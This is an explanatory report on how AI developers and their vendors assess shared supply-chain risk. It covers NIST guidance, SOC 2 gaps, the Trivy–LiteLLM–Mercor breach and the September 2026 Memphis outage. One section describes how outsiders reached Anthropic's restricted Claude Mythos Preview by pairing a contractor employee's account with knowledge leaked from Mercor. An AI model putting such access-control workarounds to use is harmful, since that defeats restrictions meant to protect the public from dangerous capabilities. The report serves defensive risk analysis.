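# How AI developers and their partners assess the risks they share

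## Who the partners are and how a company assesses them

An AI developer is a company that trains the AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of office tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Few developers do all the work themselves. They buy training material from other firms, bring in outside workers, rent computers in other companies' buildings and sell much of what they make through resellers. These relationships create risks for both sides. A break-in at a supplier can expose a developer's secrets, and a fault in a developer's model can harm a reseller's customers.

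Companies have long dealt with this through what is usually called third-party risk management. Before and after signing a contract, the customer investigates the supplier, judges what could go wrong and decides what to do about it. This suits a company that depends on one supplier at a time, but it works less well when many companies depend on one another and each sees only its own side, as is usual among AI developers and their partners.

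### Four kinds of partner

A *data vendor* sells AI developers training data, human ratings of a model's answers, or test questions. One example is a firm that pays doctors to write exam questions for a medical model. The vendor holds the data and knows who made them and on what instructions. The supply chain behind a dataset can be long. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes creators, who make or label data; hosts, who store them; aggregators, who define a collection; and users, who train on it. A host may not know that its files are part of a dataset.

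A *contractor* does work for the developer without being its employee, such as a security tester hired for three months. Contractors have access to accounts, passwords and sometimes unreleased models. Some people who do this work have no contract with the developer. They come through a staffing firm or a data vendor, and the developer relies on that firm to vet them.

A *compute provider*, such as the cloud business of Amazon or Google, rents out the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Because it holds the hardware, its engineers are the first to learn that a power line or a cooling system has failed.

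A *deployment partner* sells or hosts a developer's model, or builds it into services for others. For example, a consultancy might build a model into a hospital's record system. The partner deals directly with customers, so it knows what they use the model for and receives their complaints.

One company can play several of these roles. Amazon and Google rent out computers, but they are also sales channels for Anthropic. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through them, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

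*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, concludes that nobody in the chain from developer to deployer to user has the complete picture. The developer understands the model's limits and known failures but doesn't know how people will use it. Users know their own purposes best but may never learn of those failures. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, though the study describes them as often smaller and less technically able than developers. That description hardly fits Amazon or Google, but the division of knowledge and the study's conclusion still apply to them.

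### The vocabulary of shared risk

Risk managers have a few terms for these situations. A developer might, for example, buy medical questions from a data vendor and sell its model to hospitals through a consultancy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | An outside organisation that a company relies on directly under a contract | The data vendor |
| Fourth party | A supplier of one's supplier, with whom one has no contract | The payroll firm through which the data vendor pays its doctors |
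| Partial view | The part of a shared risk that one party can observe, given its contracts, logs and confidentiality duties | The consultancy knows which hospitals complain, but not how the developer trained the model |
| Shared dependency | A supplier, site, component or decision-maker on which two or more seemingly separate relationships rely | The data vendor and the consultancy keep their files with the same storage company |
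| Common cause | A single event that makes several things fail together | The storage company goes offline, and data deliveries and the hospital service stop on the same morning |
| Concentration risk | The danger of relying heavily on one or a few suppliers, customers or places | Half the developer's income comes through the consultancy |
| Dependency graph | A drawing or table of organisations and components, with arrows showing who relies on whom | Arrows run from the developer to the data vendor and the consultancy, and from both to the storage company |
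| Risk register | A list of identified risks, each with an owner, a likelihood, an impact and a response | "Vendor leaks questions; owner, head of purchasing; likelihood low; impact high; response, encrypt files" |
| Consolidated risk profile | One account of an organisation's total exposure, built from many separate assessments | A page for the board that combines the vendor's and the consultancy's assessments and names the storage company under both |

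### An ordinary assessment, step by step

Much of the public guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Boyens, Smith and colleagues (2022) wrote its main text on suppliers, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, for federal agencies, and private companies may follow it voluntarily. NIST last revised it in November 2024 and has proposed further updates, according to NIST's *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026). For systems that generate text, images or code, the current companion is the Generative AI Profile, published under the title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2024), which supplements the agency's voluntary AI framework. The US National Security Agency and allied agencies have since issued their own guidance on AI supply chains, according to TechInformed's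 *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

Boyens and colleagues write that buyers often cannot see how a supplier builds its technology or delivers its service, and that their visibility, understanding and control shrink with every further layer of suppliers. In NIST's view, generative AI makes this worse because training datasets may be too large for people to vet and because developers build on a limited number of existing models. When such a system fails, it can be hard to tell whose component is at fault. The steps that follow are meant to narrow this gap between buyer and supplier, but in practice the customer usually assesses only its direct suppliers, works alone, and takes much of its evidence from the supplier.

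The customer begins by listing the outside products and services it uses. For a generative-AI system, the profile suggests recording the origin of the data, the underlying model and its version, faults that others have reported, the people responsible for oversight, and any licence or privacy limits. Sheh and Geappen recommend that companies list everyone who supplies data, models, programs or infrastructure, so that they know whom to ask about each. Even a careful inventory can miss things. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a software update that adds an AI-assisted keyboard to a tablet used for medical notes. The person typing may not notice at first that software is now adding to the record, and an assessor checking purchase orders would not find it. The inventory also leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers unless somebody has asked about them.

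Next the customer ranks its suppliers by criticality, meaning how much damage would follow if one failed or an attacker got into it. Boyens and colleagues want the depth of checking to match, so a company hosting a live model might get a site visit and a minor software vendor a short form. But the customer ranks each supplier by its direct importance, so a small storage firm can rank near the bottom even if three of the top suppliers depend on it. In the October 2024 draft of a guide to researching suppliers, NIST (2024) rightly told assessors to ask whether several direct suppliers all rely on the same firm further down. To answer, the customer has to know who its suppliers' suppliers are, and NIST warned that difficulty and cost "exponentially increase" with each layer. Spreading the business across more suppliers also carries a risk, since every extra firm in the lower layers raises the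 odds that one of them is on a government exclusion list.

Before signing, the customer does its research, which the trade calls due diligence. NIST (2026) published the final guide in July 2026 as an approach to the minimum reasonable research on a potential supplier. Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026), in *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management*, give five headings:

- foreign ownership, control or influence;
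- provenance, meaning where a product and its parts come from;
- resilience;
- basic security practices;
- the layers of suppliers underneath.

Much of this work is done from public sources. The customer also sends the supplier a questionnaire, and some suppliers write their answers in advance. LiteLLM, an open-source program through which software can reach many different AI models, publishes stock answers for its customers' legal and compliance staff in *Data Privacy and Security*, including that it has passed an outside audit and that its scans found no serious vulnerabilities. Such answers save time for both sides, but they are still the supplier's account of itself, and the longer NIST guidance warns against treating a first assessment as exhaustive.

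### What an assurance report covers

Customers ask for a report from an independent assessor so that they don't have to rely on the supplier's own claims. For software companies and data centres, this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An accounting firm examines whether the supplier's controls, meaning the rules, settings and routines that protect its systems, are well designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time (Pierce 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). Every report covers security. The supplier chooses whether to add any of four other categories, which Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* defines: availability (the system is up and usable), processing integrity (the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality, and privacy (how the company handles personal information).

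A compute provider can hold a valid SOC 2 report that contains no auditor's opinion on availability, which may matter most to a developer renting its chips. None of SOC 2's five categories covers whether a data vendor had the right to sell a photograph, or whether a model's answers are true. A Type 2 report also covers only a period that has already ended.

Subcontractors are a bigger gap. A supplier's SOC report can treat them in two ways, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the supplier describes what the subcontractor does and what controls it should have, and the auditor examines neither. Carve-out is much more common, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, because the supplier can finish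 its audit without the subcontractor's cooperation. The customer then has to get assurance another way, typically from the subcontractor's own SOC report, if there is one, though that report may carve out the subcontractor's own subcontractors.

An assurance report also depends on the people who gather the evidence for it. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve steered clients to audit firms that approved reports without real testing. Delve's founder denies the allegations. If the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

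After attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, Apostol reported in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained both credentials through Delve. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM has since dropped Delve and is seeking new certification with an auditor of its own choosing. Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the affair reveals a gap between the assurances in the document and what happens inside the vendor.

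The accusation against Delve is unproven, and an honest audit might not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM. Whoever is right, it matters to customers that a number of suppliers got their evidence through one compliance platform, which made the platform a shared dependency. Someone who read the suppliers' reports one by one would have had little reason to notice this.

### After the research

The customer can use the contract to ask for information it could not otherwise get. Boyens and colleagues recommend making security requirements a condition of awarding the contract, passing them down to subcontractors where they apply, agreeing how the supplier will report vulnerabilities, incidents and disruptions, and rechecking compliance periodically. They also recommend allowing termination if the risk changes and cannot be brought back to an acceptable level. Many customers add a right to audit.

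These clauses bind only the companies that sign them. A developer can require its data vendor to impose the same duties on subcontractors, but it usually has no right to inspect those subcontractors. Suppliers must report only incidents that meet a definition of "serious" agreed beforehand, and the supplier is the first to decide whether an incident meets it. The terms also depend on bargaining power. Large suppliers design for a global market, extra demands can raise the price, and a young AI company renting from one of the biggest clouds can expect to sign something close to the standard terms.

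During the contract, the customer watches for changes such as a new owner, a product update or a political shift in the country where the supplier works. The customer's own conduct can also make an assessment out of date. Boyens and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passed a review for business-confidential data and then, as the project grew, began to receive restricted data. The supplier had not changed, but the review no longer covered its work. Accepted ways of rechecking range from site visits and outside assessments down to self-attestation, a statement by the supplier about itself. Under *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, the NIST control on this subject, reviewers also consider how well the supplier assesses its own second- and third-tier suppliers. This extends the review beyond the first contract, but it relies on the supplier's judgement.

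Each customer runs its own review, so if ten customers each get one odd answer from the same vendor, none of them sees all ten. To fix this, Boyens and colleagues propose sharing information through formal bodies such as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in one industry pool warnings. They caution that informal sharing can create legal risk, and confidentiality clauses discourage it further.

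Finally, an exit plan sets out how the customer would get its data back, shut off the supplier's access and move the work elsewhere. NIST's generative-AI profile also calls for a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. An exit plan assumes that the customer has another supplier to move to, but Sheh and Geappen point out that Nvidia's chips have few alternatives, because so much AI software depends on the company's programming platform, and that Nvidia in turn relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A developer that switches cloud companies may therefore still depend on the same chip manufacturer.

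### Why a user may still not know

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a customer that does all of this well may still be unaware of a risk that others built into an AI system it uses. They make a legal argument and did not survey firms, so the paper explains how this happens but not how common it is. Microsoft, which sells AI, paid for the research, but the paper argues that regulators should give suppliers more of the responsibility, which goes against a supplier's interests.

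Sometimes one company knows about a risk and does not tell the others it affects. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely cause of these information silos. For example, a developer's tests might show that its model misreads figures in scanned tables, and the developer might keep the results private. A bank that uses the model on loan documents through a reseller would then probably learn of the problem only after relying on a wrong figure.

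In other cases the party that created the risk is unaware of it, as with LiteLLM's publishing key. On 19 March 2026 attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, so that it would steal secrets from the automated systems that ran it. On 24 March they used a key stolen this way to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public index from which Python programmers install software, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Between those dates, LiteLLM's staff could presumably have answered any customer's questionnaire honestly and still been wrong.

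Other risks appear only when the parts are combined. Sheh and Geappen describe a hypothetical program that summarises meetings, made from a general-purpose model, extra specialist training, documents that it looks up, standing instructions and the application itself. They write that the risks from individual suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce. For example, a clinic might use such a program. Its model tends to fill gaps in a transcript with plausible wording, which does little harm in a sales meeting, and its reference library contains some outdated textbooks, which are harmless to a reader who checks the date. Together they could put an invented test result into a patient's notes, even though an assessor might have approved both suppliers.

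These causes need different remedies. A disclosure clause can get a supplier to share what it knows. If the supplier doesn't know about a risk, the customer needs evidence from outside the relationship, such as incident reports from other customers. To find a risk that comes from the combination, somebody has to test the assembled system, or put all the suppliers on one dependency graph and count a common supplier only once when adding up the risk.

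Companies also have a reason not to monitor their partners closely. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance, while thorough monitoring removes that excuse and creates a duty to step in. A developer that looks beyond its direct partners to its fourth parties learns things that a regulator may later hold against it.

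## The Mercor breach and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

At the end of March 2026 Mercor, a data vendor whose customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed a break-in. The intruders had come in through LiteLLM, which they had reached through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. Three weeks later Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release, and that information stolen from Mercor had helped them find it.

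For Meta, Mercor was a third party and LiteLLM a fourth party. Aqua Security stood one step further back.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

Aqua had already suffered one theft, which it disclosed on 1 March. It then replaced its passwords and access keys, but the work took several days and it did not cancel all the old keys at once. Aqua later explained that an attacker who still held a working key could have copied the new ones in the meantime. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes what followed to a hacking group called TeamPCP, which also tampered with tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, four days after Trivy and a day before LiteLLM.

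LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of its release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed three weaknesses in that process. Testing, scanning and publishing shared one environment. The keys for publishing a release were long-lived, and any step could read them. LiteLLM had also not set Trivy to a specific version, so its system ran the copy that the attackers had altered.

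The attackers used the stolen keys to bypass LiteLLM's release process. Their first malicious version appeared on the Python Package Index at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and the index withdrew it and a second version after about 40 minutes. Both versions collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them and sent them to the attackers.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at an outside company called FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malicious code severely disrupted his own machine. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that somebody using the owner's account then closed the public discussion of the problem, and that hundreds of bots filled it with junk. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the accounts of LiteLLM's author.

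A company could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that other AI programs might have fetched it automatically as a component. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected, because that package specifies the exact version of each component.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers that the company filed with Massachusetts, dates the intruder's access from 24 to 30 March. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes Trivy. Some press reports and one of the lawsuits against Mercor date the malicious release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own record and the dates in Mercor's letter both support 24 March.

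The March theft affected many companies besides Mercor. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked 153 gigabytes of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. This fits Mercor's description of itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. But a domain in the archive shows only that some data connected with the company leaked, and most of these companies may have lost far less than Mercor did.

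### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to produce training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks, reports that Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had hit it.

Much of what the press first reported came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data and put it up for auction. Researchers at the security company Wiz believe TeamPCP and Lapsus$ had begun working together. Mercor (2026) published its own findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's Mandiant and other outside specialists.

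| Question | Mercor's account | Claims by hackers, plaintiffs or the press |
|---|---|---|
| How much data did the intruder take? | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no total | Lapsus$ claimed as much as four terabytes |
| How many workers did it affect? | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | A class action filed on 1 April put the number at more than 40,000 |
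| What did the AI developers lose? | The impact on customer information was "very limited", because many customers use their own platforms | Wired reported that the theft might have exposed how several developers train their models |
| Did it affect Mercor's employees? | No | Lawsuits allege the loss of contractors' interview recordings, facial data and computer screenshots |

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treats the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's finding. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, attributes it to Lapsus$, and Mercor did not respond to her specific questions about the gang's claims. The figure should therefore count as the gang's claim. The gang probably did hold real data, because it had published samples, including what appeared to be workplace messages,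 support tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors.

Even if the total is right, it is a poor measure of what the developers lost. According to The Next Web, the stolen data comprised 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, so nearly three quarters of it was material about the workers. A developer's instructions for choosing and labelling training data might fill only a few documents, a tiny share of the total, but a competitor would want them more than the rest.

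Mercor's "very limited" and the plaintiffs' "more than 40,000" could describe the same group of affected workers, since 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million. Mercor's assurance about its customers is harder to judge. It told each customer what it had found about that customer, so Meta and OpenAI could each check their own part, but an outsider cannot check either.

### How customers and workers responded

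Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure, according to The Next Web. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal on 23 April that the pause was still in place.

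A pause keeps new material away from a vendor that may still have an intruder in its systems, but it does not protect files already taken. Its value therefore depends on how the customer organised its projects. A developer whose Mercor workers logged in to the developer's own platform had less to gain from stopping than one that had sent Mercor its files. Meta and OpenAI might have reached opposite decisions from the same opinion of Mercor's security because they had different amounts of material stored there.

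In June Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. If that includes Meta, the pause had ended by then. But Mercor did not name Meta and had an obvious commercial reason to make the claim.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions from workers. Plaintiffs are suing over the loss of personal data, and also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on materials that may belong to other companies. Mercor has called the claims speculative and said that it complies with the law.

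In one complaint, two plaintiffs in Texas sued Mercor together with Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, and Delve, LiteLLM's former compliance provider, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. TechInformed reported that Delve had said on 20 March that it conducts no audits and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers could see records from all three companies, which is more than any of Mercor's customers could have asked for under an ordinary contract.

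### The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, eight days after the intruder's last reported day in Mercor's systems. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working attacks. Anthropic decided against a general release because the same abilities would help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, and to about 40 more.

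The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of 21 April that a small group had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The group, which collects information about unreleased models in a private chat channel, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group said it was curious, and Bloomberg reported that it had not used the model for cyberattacks.

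The link to Mercor comes from the same Bloomberg story. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined the contractor's access with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. The claims about the group's membership, the date of first use, the contractor's role and the Mercor link all come from Bloomberg's reporting.

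The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but it doesn't show where the group learned how to find it. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor might have learned this on the job, so the Mercor link is plausible but less certain than the access itself.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the group combined knowledge of how Anthropic organises its systems with a contractor's account, each exposed through a different vendor. Either is of limited use alone, since an outsider needs an account to get in and an account holder needs to know what else is within reach. Together they gave the group access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly.

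Separate vendor files would probably have missed the risk that mattered, which was that somebody with access through one vendor would learn something that had leaked from another. Anthropic's file on Mercor might have listed the loss of training data, with a moderate impact. Its file on the contractor might have listed an employee misusing an account, with a low impact if the account was meant for minor work. Both ratings could have been fair, but the combined risk belonged in neither file. To record it, Anthropic would have needed a register organised around what it was protecting, in this case the unreleased model, and listing every vendor whose people or documents could help someone gain access to it.

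### What each party could see beforehand

The entries below are inferences from each party's role and later statements, except where a source reports the point directly.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security | Its earlier theft and its own progress in replacing keys | Whether an attacker was copying the new keys |
| LiteLLM | Its own release process, including the long-lived keys | That its copy of Trivy had turned malicious; many of the companies that installed LiteLLM indirectly |
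| Mercor | Its customers, its software and the projects stored on its own systems | How LiteLLM protected its publishing keys |
| Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as customers | Their own projects and Mercor's answers to their questions | Mercor's arrangements with their rivals, and most of the software that Mercor ran |
| Mercor's workers | Their tasks and the personal documents they had handed over | Whose model they were training |
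| Anthropic's contractor | Its employee, the employee's duties and the activity in its own environment | What had leaked from Mercor, unless the news had reached it |
| Anthropic, as owner of Mythos | The organisations it had approved and the vendors to which it had given access | Each individual user at those organisations, and what the group already knew |

Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* cites New York Magazine's reporting that Mercor deliberately withheld from workers whose AI they were training. This secrecy protects a developer's plans from thousands of temporary workers, but it also means that a worker who saw one client's instructions reused on another client's project could not have recognised the problem.

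LiteLLM and Anthropic had more information to act on than the other parties. All three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release process were in its own systems before the attack, and it needed no outside information to fix them. Anthropic appears in the table twice, as Mercor's customer and as the owner of Mythos. As a customer, it could have known about the breach from 31 March at the latest, when the news became public, and Mercor later described "direct and regular contact" with customers throughout the investigation. As the owner of Mythos, it knew which vendors had access to its systems. It therefore had about a week before the announcement to ask whether anything stored at Mercor might help a contractor's employee reach the new model. It probably could not know in that week exactly which files the thieves had, since Mercor's investigation ran until June.

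Anthropic had a similar problem with its approved partners. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable. Amazon's cloud business and Cisco were both on Anthropic's partner list, and Hudson Rock later found their domains in the stolen LiteLLM data. There is no sign that this led to any misuse of Mythos, but a partner-by-partner review would miss this kind of overlap, which a dependency graph would show.

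### What a better assessment would have caught

A developer assessing Mercor in February 2026 could have asked how many competing developers it served. Serving several rivals makes a vendor a more attractive target, because a thief can sell each customer's secrets to the others. A breach of such a vendor also disrupts all its customers' work at once. Even if Mercor had refused to name its clients, it could have said how many it had and whether the same staff, storage and accounts served all of them.

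The assessor should next ask how well each developer's work is separated from Mercor's systems. Mercor attributes the limited harm to customers to the fact that many of them work on their own platforms. A developer could have asked for a list of what stayed on Mercor's side for each project. The list should cover more than datasets, since the samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include messages and support tickets. A chat about why a batch of answers failed review, for example, can reveal a good deal about what the developer wants. The assessor should also ask when Mercor deletes this material, because an intruder cannot steal messages that have been deleted.

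Software would have been the hardest part to assess well. Security specialists recommend that suppliers keep a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program, including the components of components. If Mercor's customers had held such a list, they could have looked up LiteLLM on the afternoon of 24 March and called Mercor while the intruder was still inside. The list alone would not have kept the intruder out, because until that morning nothing was wrong with the LiteLLM versions people were using.

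Asking how the vendor updates its software would have been more useful. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, so a company that waits a day before installing any new release would have avoided them. After the attack, LiteLLM planned to adopt such a waiting period itself. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else installs the new version early and notices the problem, as McMahon did.

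LiteLLM's later history shows why an assessor should also check that repairs are complete. After March the company started to separate the stages of its release process, hired outside investigators and moved towards short-lived keys. It also hired a new compliance company, Vanta, to renew its certifications, as it announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. On 21 October attackers published another malicious version through LiteLLM's own release system. It stayed on the Python index for less than two hours and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times, by Wiz's count.

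The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the cause. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system. Staff noticed and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October and from there gained control of the company's code. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed a safeguard that required approval from one protected account, so that any two engineers together could approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' stolen credentials. LiteLLM had initially suspected a recently patched flaw, and LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.

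Aqua in March and LiteLLM in May therefore made much the same mistake. Each company knew that keys had leaked, began to replace or cancel them, and left at least one working. Both could have honestly answered "yes" to a questionnaire asking whether they replace exposed keys. An assessor could instead ask about the last incident in which keys leaked and request evidence that each old key now fails. This takes perhaps an hour for a small supplier and tests what the supplier does in practice. Changes such as the relaxed safeguard are harder to catch, since a review from the month before would have found the stricter rule in place.

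For the contractor the questions concern access limits. Anthropic, or any developer in its position, would want to know:

- which models and systems each contractor account can reach, tested by trying them and not read from a policy;
- whether an account must have explicit permission for an unreleased model, even when its user knows where the model is;
- who reviews the activity in the contractor's environment, and how soon unusual use would reach the developer;
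- whether a leak at another vendor triggers a new check of these accounts.

The second item would probably have mattered most. If Anthropic's systems had refused every account that lacked specific permission for Mythos, the knowledge from Mercor would have been useless to the group. If the contractor's employee did have permission, limits on sharing and prompt review of the logs would have mattered instead. Anthropic's April statement does not make clear whether the employee had permission.

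### The case for sharing a vendor

A developer might accept all of this and still prefer a vendor that its rivals use. Few companies can find hundreds of cardiologists or tax lawyers at short notice and keep the work confidential, and Mercor has nearly five million people registered. A large vendor can also spend more on security than a small one, and several demanding customers inspect it. Mercor, whose annualised revenue had reached $500 million by September 2025, could afford Mandiant, independent testers and round-the-clock monitoring after the breach, and every customer benefits from those.

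Spreading the work over several smaller vendors creates other difficulties, because each one adds accounts, temporary staff and another set of software. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments, so a developer with four vendors could easily have found it at more than one of them. Diversification would then have reduced the risk much less than it appeared to.

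The Mercor case only partly supports this argument. Mercor lists round-the-clock monitoring and an audit of its outside software among the steps it has taken since the incident. The list does not show what protection Mercor had before, but the intruder had access for up to a week, which gives little reason to think that scale had already brought better protection. Mercor had also grown fivefold in the six months to September 2025, and a company growing that fast may struggle to expand its security as quickly as its workload. If all its customers stayed, they may have trusted Mercor's repairs or had nowhere else to go.

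The argument is a good reason to stay with a large vendor rather than switch to a weaker one, but not to let the large vendor store everything. A developer can hire Mercor's experts and have them work on the developer's own platform, an arrangement Mercor credits with limiting the harm in March. This moves some of the risk to the developer, because hundreds of outside workers then hold accounts on its systems, much as the contractor's employee reportedly did in the Mythos case. A developer that chooses this arrangement should keep the platform for outside workers separate from the systems that run its unreleased models.

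## The Memphis data centre outage of 3 September 2026

AI developers share data centres as well as suppliers of people and data such as Mercor, and a fault in one data centre can stop several services at once. On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all began to fail within 80 minutes of one another. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computers from SpaceX, so many people suspected a common cause.

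### The morning in Pacific time

Most of the times below come from copies that monitoring services keep of the companies' public status pages, where the companies report faults. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) covers Claude, and its *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) covers ChatGPT. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) covers Cursor, a tool for writing code with models from several developers. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the end of Grok's outage. Memphis is two hours ahead of Pacific Time.

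| Pacific time | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:23 | Claude | Errors begin; Anthropic posts its first notice at 6:26 |
| 6:30 | Grok | The website, the mobile apps and the programmers' interface fail |
| 6:41 | Claude | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 7:17 | Cursor | Cursor reports errors from "an upstream Anthropic issue" |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT | A routing error begins, by OpenAI's account to the press |
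| 8:17 | ChatGPT | OpenAI fixes the routing error, by the same account |
| 8:25 | Claude | Only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are still failing |
| 8:50 | ChatGPT | OpenAI reports on its status page that it has applied a fix |
| 9:16 | Claude | Errors end |
| 9:31 | Cursor | Service returns to normal |
| 9:55 | ChatGPT | OpenAI marks the incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | Grok | SpaceXAI reports a fix |

The records for ChatGPT give different times. Pulsetic's copy puts OpenAI's first notice at 7:58 and its fix at 8:50, while IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives 7:43 and 8:17 for what looks like the same incident. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes two separate periods of errors, which may explain the difference. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three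 services were failing together for 93 minutes, the time from 7:43 until Claude recovered at 9:16. If ChatGPT's errors ended at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

Some customers took a while to learn the full extent of the outage. Cursor posted its notice 51 minutes after Anthropic's. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for staff and students, first reported a fault at OpenAI. At 8:29, two hours after Anthropic's announcement, it added that Claude was having problems too. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a general failure.

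### Anthropic's lease from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre originally built for Grok. The deal gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*. Anthropic had been so short of computers that it had capped its customers' use, and it raised the limits when it announced the deal. SpaceX had acquired xAI, Grok's developer, in January, so Anthropic was renting from a direct competitor.

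SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Connection delays, ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the combined system hard to use for training. SpaceX now uses the newer Colossus 2 and 3 for Grok, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*.

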